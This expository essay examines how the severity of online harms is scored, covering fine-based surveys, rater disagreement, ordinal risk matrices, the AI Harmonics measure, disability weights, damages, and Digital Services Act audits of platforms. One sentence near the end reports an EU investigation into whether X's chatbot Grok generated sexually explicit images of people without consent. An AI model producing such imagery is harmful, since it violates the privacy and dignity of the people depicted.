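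In every country, the gaps between harms grew towards the top of the ranking. Jiang and colleagues fitted the curve y = Ae^(kx), where y is the severity score and x is the rank, from 1 for the mildest harm to 66 for the worst. On this curve, severity doubles about every 24 places in the United States (k = 0.029) and about every 46 places in India (k = 0.015).

The curves fit well, explaining between 89 and 95 per cent of the variation. But the researchers sorted the scores from lowest to highest before fitting, which makes a good fit more likely for any smooth rising curve. The US curve also fits poorly at the ends. It implies that the worst harm is about 6.6 times as severe as the mildest, while the actual scores differ by a factor of almost 15. "Roughly exponential" is a fair description, but the exact growth rates are less reliable.

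That factor of 15 compares images of child exploitation, which scored 258,633, with clickbait, which scored 17,453. On the five-point scale, the same two harms scored 4.68 and 2.48, a ratio of only 1.88. The researchers conclude that the five-point scale hides how much worse the most severe harms are. This is plausible, but the two measures also used different questions, and someone can be only a little more upset by one post than another and still want a far higher fine for it. The ratio of 1.88 also depends on how the levels are numbered, and would be about 2.5 if they ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5.

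### How capping and rescaling changed the answers

Some participants entered enormous fines, including one of 10¹⁷ dollars, far more than all the money in the world. Jiang and colleagues therefore lowered the top 5 per cent of answers to the 95th percentile. This stops a few people from dominating the averages, but it also removes some sincere judgements that the worst harms are vastly worse than the rest.

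They then rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. Without some adjustment, they could not have compared dollars with Turkish lira, or a participant who thinks in tens with one who thinks in millions. The adjustment changes the ratios, though, as two invented participants show:

| | Clickbait | Intimate photograph | Child exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
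| First person's fines | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| After rescaling | 0 | 50,000 | 550,000 |
| Second person's fines | $900 | $950 | $1,000 |
| After rescaling | 0 | 275,000 | 550,000 |

One person thinks child exploitation deserves 100 times the fine for clickbait, while another thinks it deserves 1.1 times as much. After rescaling, their answers for those two harms are identical. Rescaling also caps every score at 550,000, although the researchers had wanted to avoid a ceiling.

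The factor of 15 is therefore a ratio between averages of rescaled answers, and it may not match what any participant believed. Capping probably made it smaller, but setting each person's lowest answer to 0 probably made it larger, because subtracting the same amount from two numbers increases the ratio between them. The rescaled data can't be used to calculate how many cases of spam equal one case of child exploitation imagery, although Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such scores this way.

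The finding that gaps widen towards the top is more reliable, because rescaling changes all the gaps in one person's answers by the same proportion. Gaps that widened before rescaling still widen afterwards. But people may choose amounts of money in round multiples, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, which would produce widening gaps whatever they were pricing.

Fines may measure blame as well as harm. Vahed, Goanta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral judgment of objectionable online content*, showed images to 294 social media users in the EU, with a note on whether the poster liked or disliked each one. Participants objected more to a morally negative image when the poster approved of it. Approval might make an image more harmful, for example by encouraging violence, but it could also just make the poster seem a worse person. In the photograph example, someone might fine the man more for posting the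 picture out of spite than for posting it by accident, even though the woman's colleagues would have seen it either way.

### Why people disagree, and what training can change

People can give the same harm different grades because someone made a mistake, because the rubric is vague, or because they have different values or experience. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction and recommends better training and quality control for mistakes, clearer wording for vague rules, and deliberation about whose views to include when values differ.

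One moderator might make a mistake, such as missing the caption that names the woman in the photograph. Two careful moderators might give different grades for breadth because the rubric doesn't specify whether to count victims or viewers. Or they might read the rubric the same way and still disagree about how much a loss of privacy matters.

Training raters works best when their disagreements come from mistakes. In one round of annotation for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters gave the same answer about whether a text contained stigma 62 per cent of the time. In the next round, with two returning raters and a newcomer, the figure fell to 39 per cent. The newcomer found stigma in 67 per cent of the texts, compared with 30 and 25 per cent for the other two. More training would probably have narrowed that gap, but the numbers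 don't show whether the newcomer had misunderstood the instructions or had a broader idea of stigma.

Discussion can help repair a vague rubric. For *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians independently graded the severity of stigma, then discussed cases where their scores differed by more than one point. They reached a consensus on most of these cases. Some discussions revealed situations that the rubric had not anticipated, so the researchers updated it. Testing a revised rubric requires checking whether two people who weren't part of the discussion agree when they use it.

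Differences in values are harder to remove. Jafari and colleagues interviewed their three psychiatrists and found coherent but incompatible approaches to treatment. One put immediate safety first, another put more weight on keeping the person engaged, and another on the person's culture. Two psychiatrists could therefore follow the rubric carefully and still disagree about a reply that sends a suicidal user straight to a crisis line. One focused on safety might prefer that reply, while a colleague might worry that it would end the conversation.

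A vague rule can conceal a difference in values, and Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a rule often means choosing between values. For example, one participant in Scheuerman and colleagues' study gave non-consensual images a lower grade because he blamed himself. If a platform added a rule that sending a picture to a partner never lowers the grade, its moderators would agree more often. That agreement would come from learning the rule, and users in Egypt and Brazil, or the people in the pictures, might still choose a different grade.

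### What happens to a split grade

When raters still disagree, researchers usually need one final grade, and how they choose it can matter as much as the rubric. Suppose one rater grades the photograph "low" and another grades it "high". Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, would record it as "medium", which neither rater chose. Their "medium" videos therefore include some that raters agreed were moderately harmful and some that raters strongly disagreed about. Curry and colleagues averaged the two grades for each TikTok video, which has much the same effect.

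In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded the harm that bad medical recommendations could do to patients. When two clinicians disagreed, the researchers kept the more severe grade, so the photograph would count as "high". This rule is cautious, but only 114 of the recommendations had a second rater, and those will tend to look more harmful than the rest simply because two people graded them.

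A majority vote, which Yao and colleagues used for the disaster claims, would make the photograph's grade depend on a third rater. Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping the individual ratings instead of replacing them with a consensus. Anyone using the data could then see that one rater graded the photograph "low" and another "high".

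## Can severity scores be multiplied, averaged or compared across kinds of harm?

Averaging a "low" grade and a "high" grade to get "medium" assumes that the levels are evenly spaced. Multiplying severity by probability, as X does in its grid, makes the stronger assumption that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2. An ordinal scale supports neither assumption, so a company's priorities can depend on which numbers someone picked as labels.

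### The relabelling test

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning. Converting inches to feet multiplies every length by the same constant, so ratios stay the same. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also adds a constant, so ratios change but equal differences stay equal. On an ordinal scale, any set of numbers that keeps the levels in the same order works equally well.

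Statisticians call these changes permissible transformations. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the rule Stevens drew from them, which is to use only statistics that give the same answer for every legitimate set of numbers. A conclusion from an ordinal scale should therefore hold under any relabelling that keeps the order.

Multiplication fails this test. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists several ways to number the same five levels, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Suppose a company compares two risks and applies the second numbering only to severity:

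| Risk | Probability | Severity level | Score with labels 1 to 5 | Score with doubling labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Second lowest | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| B | 2 | Second highest | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 8 = 16 |

Risk A comes first with the usual labels and risk B with the doubling ones, although nobody has changed their mind about either risk.

If one risk is at least as probable and at least as severe as another, it scores at least as high with any positive labels. This condition applies to 200 of the 300 pairs of different cells in a five-by-five grid. In the other 100, one risk is more probable and the other more severe, so either can score higher, depending on the labels chosen.

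Adding the two grades doesn't solve the problem, and it can rank risks differently from multiplying them. Grades of 5 and 1 have a larger sum than grades of 2 and 3 (6 against 5) but a smaller product (5 against 6). The risk consultant Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, nevertheless adds likelihood and consequence and writes that multiplying would work just as well for setting priorities.

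Adding levels makes sense on a logarithmic scale. If each step up means ten times the probability or loss, adding the levels multiplies the underlying quantities. Krisper describes a hazard analysis for cars that adds grades in this way. But someone must measure the quantity before anyone can know that a step is tenfold, and nobody has done that for humiliation.

Averages fail the relabelling test too. Suppose two reviewers both give one post a 4, but give another a 5 and a 2. The first post has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. With the doubling labels, the averages are 8 and 9, so the second post ranks higher.

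The median can be used with severity grades because renumbering the levels doesn't change which grade is in the middle, as long as their order is kept. If three reviewers grade a photograph "low", "high" and "high", the median is "high". If only two reviewers grade it, one "low" and one "high", there is no middle grade to report.

Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results", but wrote that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Some later statisticians thought his list of permitted statistics too rigid, and preferred to ask whether the assumptions behind a particular calculation are plausible. That seems reasonable, but it means that anyone who averages severity grades should have some reason to think the steps are roughly equal. In the eight-country survey, the gaps between harms widened towards the top, which suggests that the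 steps are not equal.

### Cox's results on risk matrices

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Tony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Such a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

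Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably get the top frequency grade, but the ounce counts as negligible and the ten pounds as marginal or critical. The first leak is therefore rated a medium risk and the second a high risk, even though the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

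Cox also set a minimum condition for a matrix, called weak consistency. As the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, it requires every risk in the top (red) band to be larger than every risk in the bottom (green) band. A red cell therefore can't share an edge with a green one, because the size of the risk changes along the edge, and a red risk near the lower end would be smaller than a green risk near the upper end. In a review of 30 oil-industry papers, the Society of Petroleum Engineers reports that most did not colour their matrices consistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

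Cox shows that when frequency falls as severity rises, a risk matrix can rank risks less accurately than a coin toss. Suppose both run from 0 to 1, and the size of a risk is frequency times severity. A simple matrix rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. In a set of risks whose two values always add up to 0.75, every "low" risk is larger than every "medium" one. For example, a risk with 0.375 on both has a size of about 0.14 and is rated "low", while a risk with a frequency of 0.15 and a severity of 0.6 has a size of 0.09 and is rated "medium".

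Online platforms may often be in this position, since spam is common and mild while the worst harms are rare.

These results all assume that each risk has a true size, such as pounds of fuel per week, that someone can check the matrix against. Humiliation has no such figure, so neither a platform nor its critics can prove whether the platform's matrix ranked two humiliating posts in the right order.

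### When the score makes the decision

Talbot accepts most of Cox's points but thinks Cox misses what a matrix is for. He argues that a matrix gets people in a workshop talking about risks, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that it is only an aid to making decisions. He also argues that if a risk is in the top ten, it hardly matters whether it is third or fourth.

One of his examples is a leaking pipe in an office kitchen, where someone might slip. The risk is low, so a company that followed only the matrix might leave the pipe for months. But a sensible manager would call a plumber, because the repair is cheap.

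In a later article, *Yet another article about risk matrices*, Talbot (2023) also writes that multiplying likelihood by consequence sets a matrix up to fail, and that many organisations do it anyway. He concedes that there is little research on the benefits of matrices, such as better discussion. Cox doubted even that matrices help people focus on the most serious problems. He wrote that this assumption "is not necessarily justified", in a passage quoted by the software company Wolters Kluwer.

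The defence works when people are free to overrule the score, as Talbot's manager is. It works less well when a rule attaches consequences to the score. In the hazard analysis for cars, engineers grade severity, exposure and controllability, and the total determines a safety level from A to D. Krisper writes that moving a borderline case from D to C can halve the development effort. However good their discussion was, the engineers have to build what the level requires. Similarly, a service in Britain that grades two kinds of illegal content as medium becomes "multi-risk" and has to do what that category requires.

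Some weather services use a risk matrix to set the level of a public warning. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) shows that this can produce a lower warning for the more threatening forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 9 per cent chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. If "possible" begins at 10 per cent, all three are "unlikely", and the service issues no warning. Another forecaster gives an 11 per cent chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, which triggers a yellow warning. The first forecast is more threatening, since it gives a 27 per cent chance of at least moderate rain.

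Taggart and Wilke solve this without multiplication. They define the levels as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", and the forecaster picks a likelihood for each. The service decides in advance which warning each cell of the grid triggers, and the warning can never fall as likelihood or severity rises. It then issues the highest warning that any of the forecaster's choices triggers. Under this rule, the first forecast gets at least a yellow warning.

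A platform could copy this design. Its managers would then have to decide openly whether, say, a likely moderate harm deserves more attention than an unlikely severe one, instead of relying on multiplication. But Taggart and Wilke also check forecasts against measured rainfall, and define "severe or worse" in their example as more than 150 millimetres in 24 hours, whereas a platform has no equivalent way to measure distress.

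### How far AI Harmonics gets with order alone

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, propose a measure for ranking categories of AI harm when severity is only ordinal. They call it AIH and calculate it as follows:

1. Put the severity levels in order and number them from 1 to M.
2. For one category of harm, work out the share of incidents at each level.
3. Starting from the lowest level, plot the running total of these shares against the level number divided by M, and join the points.
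4. Measure the area under the line. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a more harmful category.

The area under the line equals (average level − 0.5) / M, where M is the number of levels. Suppose there are five levels, all privacy incidents are at level 3, and the financial incidents are split evenly between levels 1 and 4. The area is (3 − 0.5) / 5 = 0.5 for privacy and (2.5 − 0.5) / 5 = 0.4 for financial incidents, so privacy ranks as the more harmful category.

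The measure Vei and colleagues use assumes equal steps between levels, which they wanted to avoid. They replace an assessor's labels with 1, 2, 3 and so on, then average those evenly spaced numbers. They write that the measure depends only on the order of the levels, which is true in the sense that only the order of the original labels affects the result.

Suppose an assessor adds two levels between 3 and 4, and no incident belongs in either. The worse financial incidents are now at level 6 of 7, so AIH for financial harm becomes (3.5 − 0.5) / 7, or about 0.43. For privacy it falls to about 0.36. Financial harm now ranks first, although the incidents are in the same order as before.

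AIH also doesn't measure concentration, although Vei and colleagues say it does. On a nine-level scale, a category with every incident at level 5 gets the same value as one with half its incidents at level 1 and half at level 9. By their own formula, AIH is a linear function of an older measure, the Criticality Index, so the two were bound to agree, yet they treat the close match as support for AIH.

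The researchers tested AIH on 816 expert annotations from AIAAIC, an open repository of AI incidents. The annotations recorded who was harmed but not how badly, so the researchers ranked nine groups of victims instead. From lowest to highest, these were artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, governments and the general public. Under this ranking, harm to a government is worse than harm to a vulnerable person, however much that person suffers.

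Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73 each. Financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent attention. The political result depends heavily on the ranking, though, because harms to governments and the public automatically score high under it. Vei and colleagues describe the ranking as illustrative and also calculated the range of each score under other rankings. For political and economic harms, the range was 0.13 to 0.86.

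A further test randomly swapped groups in the ranking up to five times. The order of the harm categories barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.97. This shows that small disagreements about the ranking don't matter much, but putting vulnerable people at the top and governments at the bottom would be a larger change than those tested.

A stricter method would compare the share of incidents at or above each level. If one category has a larger share at every cut-off, such as "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse", it is the more severe category under any relabelling. In the five-level example, privacy has the larger share at level 3 or above (all incidents, against half of the financial ones), but financial harm has the larger share at level 4 or above (half, against none). The order of the levels is therefore not enough to rank the two categories. An analyst who still wants a ranking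 has to say how much worse level 4 is than level 3.

### Disability weights

Health researchers have tried to measure how much worse one condition is than another. The Global Burden of Disease studies count lost health in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which combine years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. Each condition has a disability weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a loss equivalent to death. A year lived with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as a fifth of a year lost.

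In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), Salomon, Vos and colleagues estimated disability weights for 220 conditions. They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Participants read short descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one.

Each answer only ranks two conditions, but many answers together can suggest how far apart the conditions are. If nearly everyone picks the same person, the statistical model treats the two conditions as far apart, and if people split evenly, it treats them as equal. In the simplest such model, the chance of choosing person i over person j is Φ(vᵢ − vⱼ), where vᵢ is the position of person i's condition on the scale and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 69 per cent majority then means a gap of about 0.5, and an 84 per cent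 majority means a gap of about 1.

This step assumes that the more people agree on which of two conditions is worse, the further apart the conditions are in severity, which isn't always true. Everyone would agree that someone with two paper cuts is less healthy than someone with one, although the difference is tiny. The method works best when conditions differ in many ways and people make some mistakes in comparing them.

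The comparisons alone don't show where death belongs on the scale. To find out, the researchers asked some online participants to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. If someone thinks preventing 5,000 cases of a condition does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the condition's implied weight is 0.2. The researchers asked only the online group these questions, and 93 per cent of that group had higher education, so they can't tell whether people in the household surveys would make the same trade-offs.

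The results place mental and physical conditions on one scale:

| Condition | Disability weight |
|---|---|
| Mild anxiety disorder | 0.030 |
| Moderate anxiety disorder | 0.149 |
| Loss of one leg, long term, untreated | 0.164 |
| Moderate depressive episode | 0.406 |
| Severe anxiety disorder | 0.523 |
| Severe depressive episode | 0.655 |

The surveys also agreed closely with the pooled results. The correlation was at least 0.9 everywhere except Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues suggest the agreement may be partly because they asked about health rather than welfare, which depends more on a person's circumstances and preferences.

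However, small changes in wording can greatly change a weight. The weight for complete hearing loss rose from 0.033 to 0.215 when researchers revised its description, according to *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* by Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues.

These weights could measure part of the harm from the photograph. If the woman had a moderate anxiety disorder for six months, the loss would be 0.149 × 0.5, or about 0.07 DALYs, equivalent to 27 days of healthy life. If she were deeply humiliated but never became ill, the loss would be zero. Similarly, infertility has a weight of about 0.01, which may be a fair estimate of lost health but reflects little of what infertility means to someone who wanted children.

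Researchers already count the effects of bullying through the illnesses it leads to. *Rising global burden of anxiety disorders among adolescents and young adults* attributes about 1.7 million DALYs worldwide in 2021 (uncertainty range about 0.65 million to 3.4 million) to anxiety disorders from bullying among people aged 10 to 24. A bullied child who develops no disorder adds nothing to the total. *Temporal Patterns and Predictive Factors of Childhood Depressive Disorders Across Asia* uses the same approach for depression, with figures up to 2023.

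This method measures almost none of the damage to an election. Researchers could count the injuries from a riot or the anxiety of threatened poll workers, but fraud that changed the result but made nobody ill would score zero.

### Court damages and willingness to pay

Money is measured on a ratio scale, so people can add and multiply amounts of it, but twice the money does not necessarily mean twice the harm.

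Courts award money for humiliation and distress. In *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), an English judge awarded about £97,000 to a woman whose former partner had secretly filmed her and posted the images on a pornographic website. About £60,000 of that was for her injury, and the rest covered financial losses. In the same year, a Texas jury awarded $200 million for mental anguish, plus $1 billion in punitive damages, to a woman whose former boyfriend had shared intimate images of her.

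Few people would conclude that the second woman suffered more than two thousand times as much. A damages award measures what courts in a particular legal system consider fair compensation, given the evidence and earlier awards. Using it as a measure of severity assumes that courts treat similar cases alike, which may be roughly true among judges in one country but isn't true between England and Texas. Punitive damages also depend on how blameworthy the defendant was. The cases that reach court are unusual too, since many victims can't afford to sue or don't want the publicity.

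Legal compensation rarely measures damage to an election, because courts compensate particular parties for their own losses. In 2023 Fox News agreed to pay $787.5 million to the voting-machine company Dominion over false claims about the 2020 US presidential election. The payment settled Dominion's claim about its own reputation and business and did not put a price on what voters lost.

Economists can instead ask what people would pay to avoid a harm. Suppose 10,000 users would each pay €5 to reduce their risk of an intimate-image leak by 1 in 1,000. Together they would pay €50,000 to prevent ten expected cases, or €5,000 per case. This figure can include humiliation, at least for people who can imagine it accurately. But what people would pay depends on their income as well as their preferences, so a poor user who offers €1 may dread a leak as much as a rich one who offers €100.

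The answer also depends on what people think they already own. In an experiment by Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein, shoppers seemed to value privacy much more when they already had it. They could have a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that recorded them under their name. About half of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, but only about a tenth of those who started with the $12 card switched.

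A survey could also ask voters how much they would pay to protect an election from interference. Adding up their answers would give richer voters more influence over the total, which is awkward when measuring damage to a system that gives everyone one vote.

### Harms that may not share a scale

Pounds of spilled fuel can be added together, but it is much less clear how to add one woman's lost privacy to a town's lost trust in its elections. Scales often make this difficulty easy to miss by using the same words or numbers for different kinds of harm. On MIT FutureTech's scale, a leak of data on 2 million people and an accident with mass casualties are both "severe", but nobody has shown that they are equally bad. Krisper criticises a similar scale in failure mode and effects analysis, a common engineering method, for putting annoyances, failures of secondary functions, failures of primary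 functions and safety failures on a single ranking from 1 to 10.

Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, argue that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equal. A common argument for this relies on slightly improving one of two options. Suppose a safety team can prevent either 50 leaks of intimate images or one campaign of false polling dates, and its members can't say which would be better. If the two were equal, preventing 51 leaks should be clearly better than stopping the campaign. Most of the team would probably still be undecided, which suggests that the original options weren't equal.

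The team may only be unsure which harm is worse. People who can't tell which of two jars holds more coins will also hesitate after someone adds a coin to one of them, although one jar may well hold more. But counting the coins would settle that question, whereas the team could know every consequence of the leaks and the campaign and still not know how to weigh privacy against trust. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that such options can be "on a par", so that people can compare them sensibly even though no number expresses the result.

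In practice, limited resources force a ranking anyway. If the team has money for only one project and chooses the leaks, it has treated 50 leaks as at least as important as one campaign. Leaving the budget as it was to avoid the comparison would also favour one harm over the other.

Someone does have to choose, but a choice doesn't show that a common scale existed beforehand. Suppose that next year the same money could prevent either 200 leaks or one similar campaign, and the team chooses the campaign. Together, its decisions imply that 50 leaks matter at least as much as 200. The team may have changed its mind, or different people may have attended the meeting, but in either case its choices don't reveal a stable exchange rate between leaks and campaigns.

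Writing down the implied rate each time would at least expose such contradictions. A company could also reserve a minimum budget for each kind of harm, so that it would still have money to help victims of image abuse during a surge in spam. It would still have to weigh one harm against another to set those minimums.

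## Have auditors and regulators been able to check the scores?

Auditors and regulators have mostly checked how companies arrive at their risk scores and have rarely tested the severity grades themselves. The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, went furthest when it rejected one company's estimate of how likely a harm was. It does not appear to have replaced any company's severity grade with its own.

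### What an audit covers

Article 37 of the Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks each duty separately, from publishing a contact address to assessing systemic risks. To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bans fees that depend on the result and limits the other work the auditor can do for the company.

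The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty. Under the Commission's rules for auditors, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A company could therefore fail because of its advertising archive even if its risk assessment passed, so readers can learn little about the scores from the overall opinion. A company that receives recommendations has a month to explain how it will follow them or why it won't.

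An auditor can check whether a company considered severity, applied its own method and kept the evidence. Checking whether "high" was the right grade for intimate images is harder, because the Act doesn't define severity levels to compare it with.

Auditors can come closer to testing a grade through reperformance, in which a second person applies the company's method to the recorded evidence and sees whether they reach the same score. This is more demanding than repeating the arithmetic. Anyone can calculate that X's three grades of 4 for gender-based violence have a weighted average of 4, but a second assessor would also have to arrive at the 4 for breadth. To do that, she would need to know how many victims X assumed, where that number came from and how many victims count as "high".

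The accounting firm EY passed Google's risk assessment in an audit but asked for records detailed enough to reproduce the risk ratings. A company's risk assessment can apparently pass an audit before anyone can reproduce its ratings from the records.

An auditor and the original assessor can agree on a score that is wrong. X's 2023 formula gives low scores to grave harms with few victims, so two assessors who applied it correctly would both reproduce those scores. Specialists with the same rubric also often choose different levels for the same case, so an auditor would need to know how often competent assessors normally agree before treating a one-level difference as an error.

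### X's audits in 2024 and 2025

FTI Consulting audited X for the year to August 2024 and reported 72 findings in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*. According to FTI, X completed its first risk assessment late, but the process otherwise complied with the Act. FTI also found that X's process for systemic risks was "not rigorous enough". It wanted X to assess each of its recommender systems (the software that chooses which posts people see) and monitor their risks continuously.

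Those two findings are probably compatible, because Article 34 has separate paragraphs on carrying out an assessment and on the factors it must consider, which include recommender systems. X could have met the first requirement but not the second.

X also failed to preserve the documents behind its risk assessments, although the Act requires companies to keep them for at least three years. Without those documents, nobody can repeat the scoring. To find out why X gave the breadth of intimate-image abuse a 4, for example, an assessor would have to ask the people who chose that score, and they may have left the company.

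FTI found X's safeguards ineffective in reducing systemic risks and criticised the company for not measuring how well they worked. If such measurements had justified a 4 instead of a 3 for X's safeguards against gender-based violence in 2023, the residual risk would have been high instead of medium.

FTI writes that it could collect less evidence in some areas of its audit because X regarded some information as commercially or legally privileged.

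X has cited regulatory uncertainty in its defence. That is a reasonable point about how to grade severity, but a poor excuse for the missing documents, because the duty to keep them for three years is clear.

X used a different auditor the next year, the accounting firm BDO. BDO examined the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, and its overall opinion was again negative. But BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* contains no conclusion on whether X properly assessed its systemic risks or took adequate measures against them.

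This was because the Commission was already investigating X over ten of the 75 duties in the audit, including those two. BDO writes that it could not design adequate tests because it lacked sufficient documentation of the reasons and criteria behind the investigation. No relevant case had arisen under another 14 duties, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures for them. It reached a positive conclusion on the other 51, sometimes with comments. BDO adds that its overall opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten duties under investigation.

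The audit therefore left out the duties about which the Commission had formally raised doubts. An investigation doesn't have to stop an auditor from reaching conclusions. FTI began auditing X three months after the Commission opened its case against the company in December 2023, and still reached conclusions on risk assessment.

BDO also describes difficulties that would exist even without an investigation. It calls risk assessment "inherently judgmental" and warns that different but acceptable ways of measuring compliance can produce materially different results. X is responsible for interpreting its own duties and developing any benchmarks it needs. If X defined "a moderate number of users" as anything up to 10 million, an auditor could confirm that X had applied the definition consistently even if the definition wasn't sensible.

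Auditors can still disagree with a company on substance. In its 2026 assessment, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would push people to less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI rejected this reasoning. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. It overruled a judgement about safeguards, which is easier than overruling a grade for how badly pornography harms a child. The repeated failure also suggests that a negative audit alone does not make a company change its practices.

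### What outsiders can check in the published assessments

Researchers and campaigners can usually see only the public versions of the assessments. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, read three rounds of them, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, focusing on fundamental rights.

Each assessment is more than 100 pages long, and companies generally list their risk categories and severity criteria. But ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* criticises the companies for not disclosing what level of risk they consider acceptable, or which metrics and benchmarks they used to grade each risk. The later reports were better organised, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content.

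TikTok graded its residual risk to fundamental rights as "medium" in 2025. It named the five rights it considered most relevant, but did not explain how it chose them or say how severe and likely the effects on each were. The grade could mean a high risk to one right and a low risk to the other four, or a medium risk to all five. Readers could not tell which, though the two situations would call for quite different safeguards.

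ECNL similarly complains that X sorts its risks into three tiers without disclosing the thresholds or criteria for each. The complaint fits X's later assessments better than its first, which included the score bands for every risk level.

Companies also publish statistics that give little support to their claims. X labelled some posts to restrict their reach, and reported that users appealed against about 2 per cent of the labels and won about 1 per cent of those appeals. It concluded that the labels were roughly 99 per cent accurate. But users didn't appeal against the other 98 per cent, which may have been correct, or users may not have noticed them or expected to win. ECNL points out that the figure also covers only one type of label and doesn't show how well X prevents the spread of illegal content.

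Appeals succeeded much more often at YouTube and TikTok. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about moderation decisions and reversed 247,357 decisions, or about 51 per cent. TikTok received more than 3 million complaints and restored around 1.3 million items, or about 43 per cent, although it reported that its automated moderation was over 98 per cent accurate. ECNL treats the reversals as errors and criticises both companies for not discussing them in their risk assessments.

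People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so these figures don't mean that YouTube gets half of its decisions wrong. TikTok's two figures may also be compatible, because a platform that removed 100 million items and was right about 98 per cent of them would make 2 million mistakes, enough for 1.3 million successful appeals.

The reversals also don't test severity grades. They concern whether a post broke the rules, and a restored post could be anything from a recipe to a report of police violence. They are still relevant to the score for risk to freedom of expression, because wrongful removals limit that freedom. A company that grades this risk as "medium" ought to explain how it took hundreds of thousands of reversals into account.

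A single grade for the whole EU can also hide differences between countries. ECNL found that X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. If the woman in the photograph example wrote her report in one of those languages, X's average performance would be a poor guide to how it would handle her case.

The 2026 assessments still have some gaps. According to Scott and Jahangir, X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but discussed this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. A severity grade that considers only images from other services would leave out that possibility.

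### What companies measure internally

Lawsuits in the United States have revealed evidence that the EU assessments leave out. State governments, school districts and families are suing Meta, TikTok and other companies over alleged harm to minors, and the courts have released some of the companies' internal documents. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares these documents with what Meta and TikTok told the EU about their safeguards.

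In its EU assessments, TikTok presents screen-time tools as an important protection for young users. Internally, its leadership initially accepted new tools of this kind only if they reduced time on the app by no more than 5 per cent. One internal table shows that a tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spent more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok. A 5 per cent cut would reduce 242 minutes by about 12, leaving nearly four hours.

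TikTok also tested the tools by comparing users who had them with users who didn't. According to an expert for the plaintiffs, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 minutes at weekends. Such a result would help an auditor judge how much the tools reduce risk. TikTok's 2025 assessment includes figures that are harder to interpret. For example, it reports that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out particular words or hashtags, but not whether the filters worked or how many other users needed them.

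Internal data from the lawsuits also show that often fewer than 2 per cent of minors adopted key safety tools, such as parental controls and screen-time management. Meta correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. If 2 per cent of minors used such a tool, and it halved their time on the app from an average level, minors' total time on it would fall by only about 1 per cent. An assessment that only lists the tool could make it seem much more effective.

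An internal TikTok document sets a numerical threshold for harm, labeling use of six hours or more a day "objective harmful usage", and another cites studies that connect this much use with a higher risk of depression. Hours of use only roughly indicate distress, since a teenager may spend six hours chatting happily or be miserable after one. But two assessors with the same usage data would count the same people as meeting the threshold, which they could not do with a level defined only as "high gravity".

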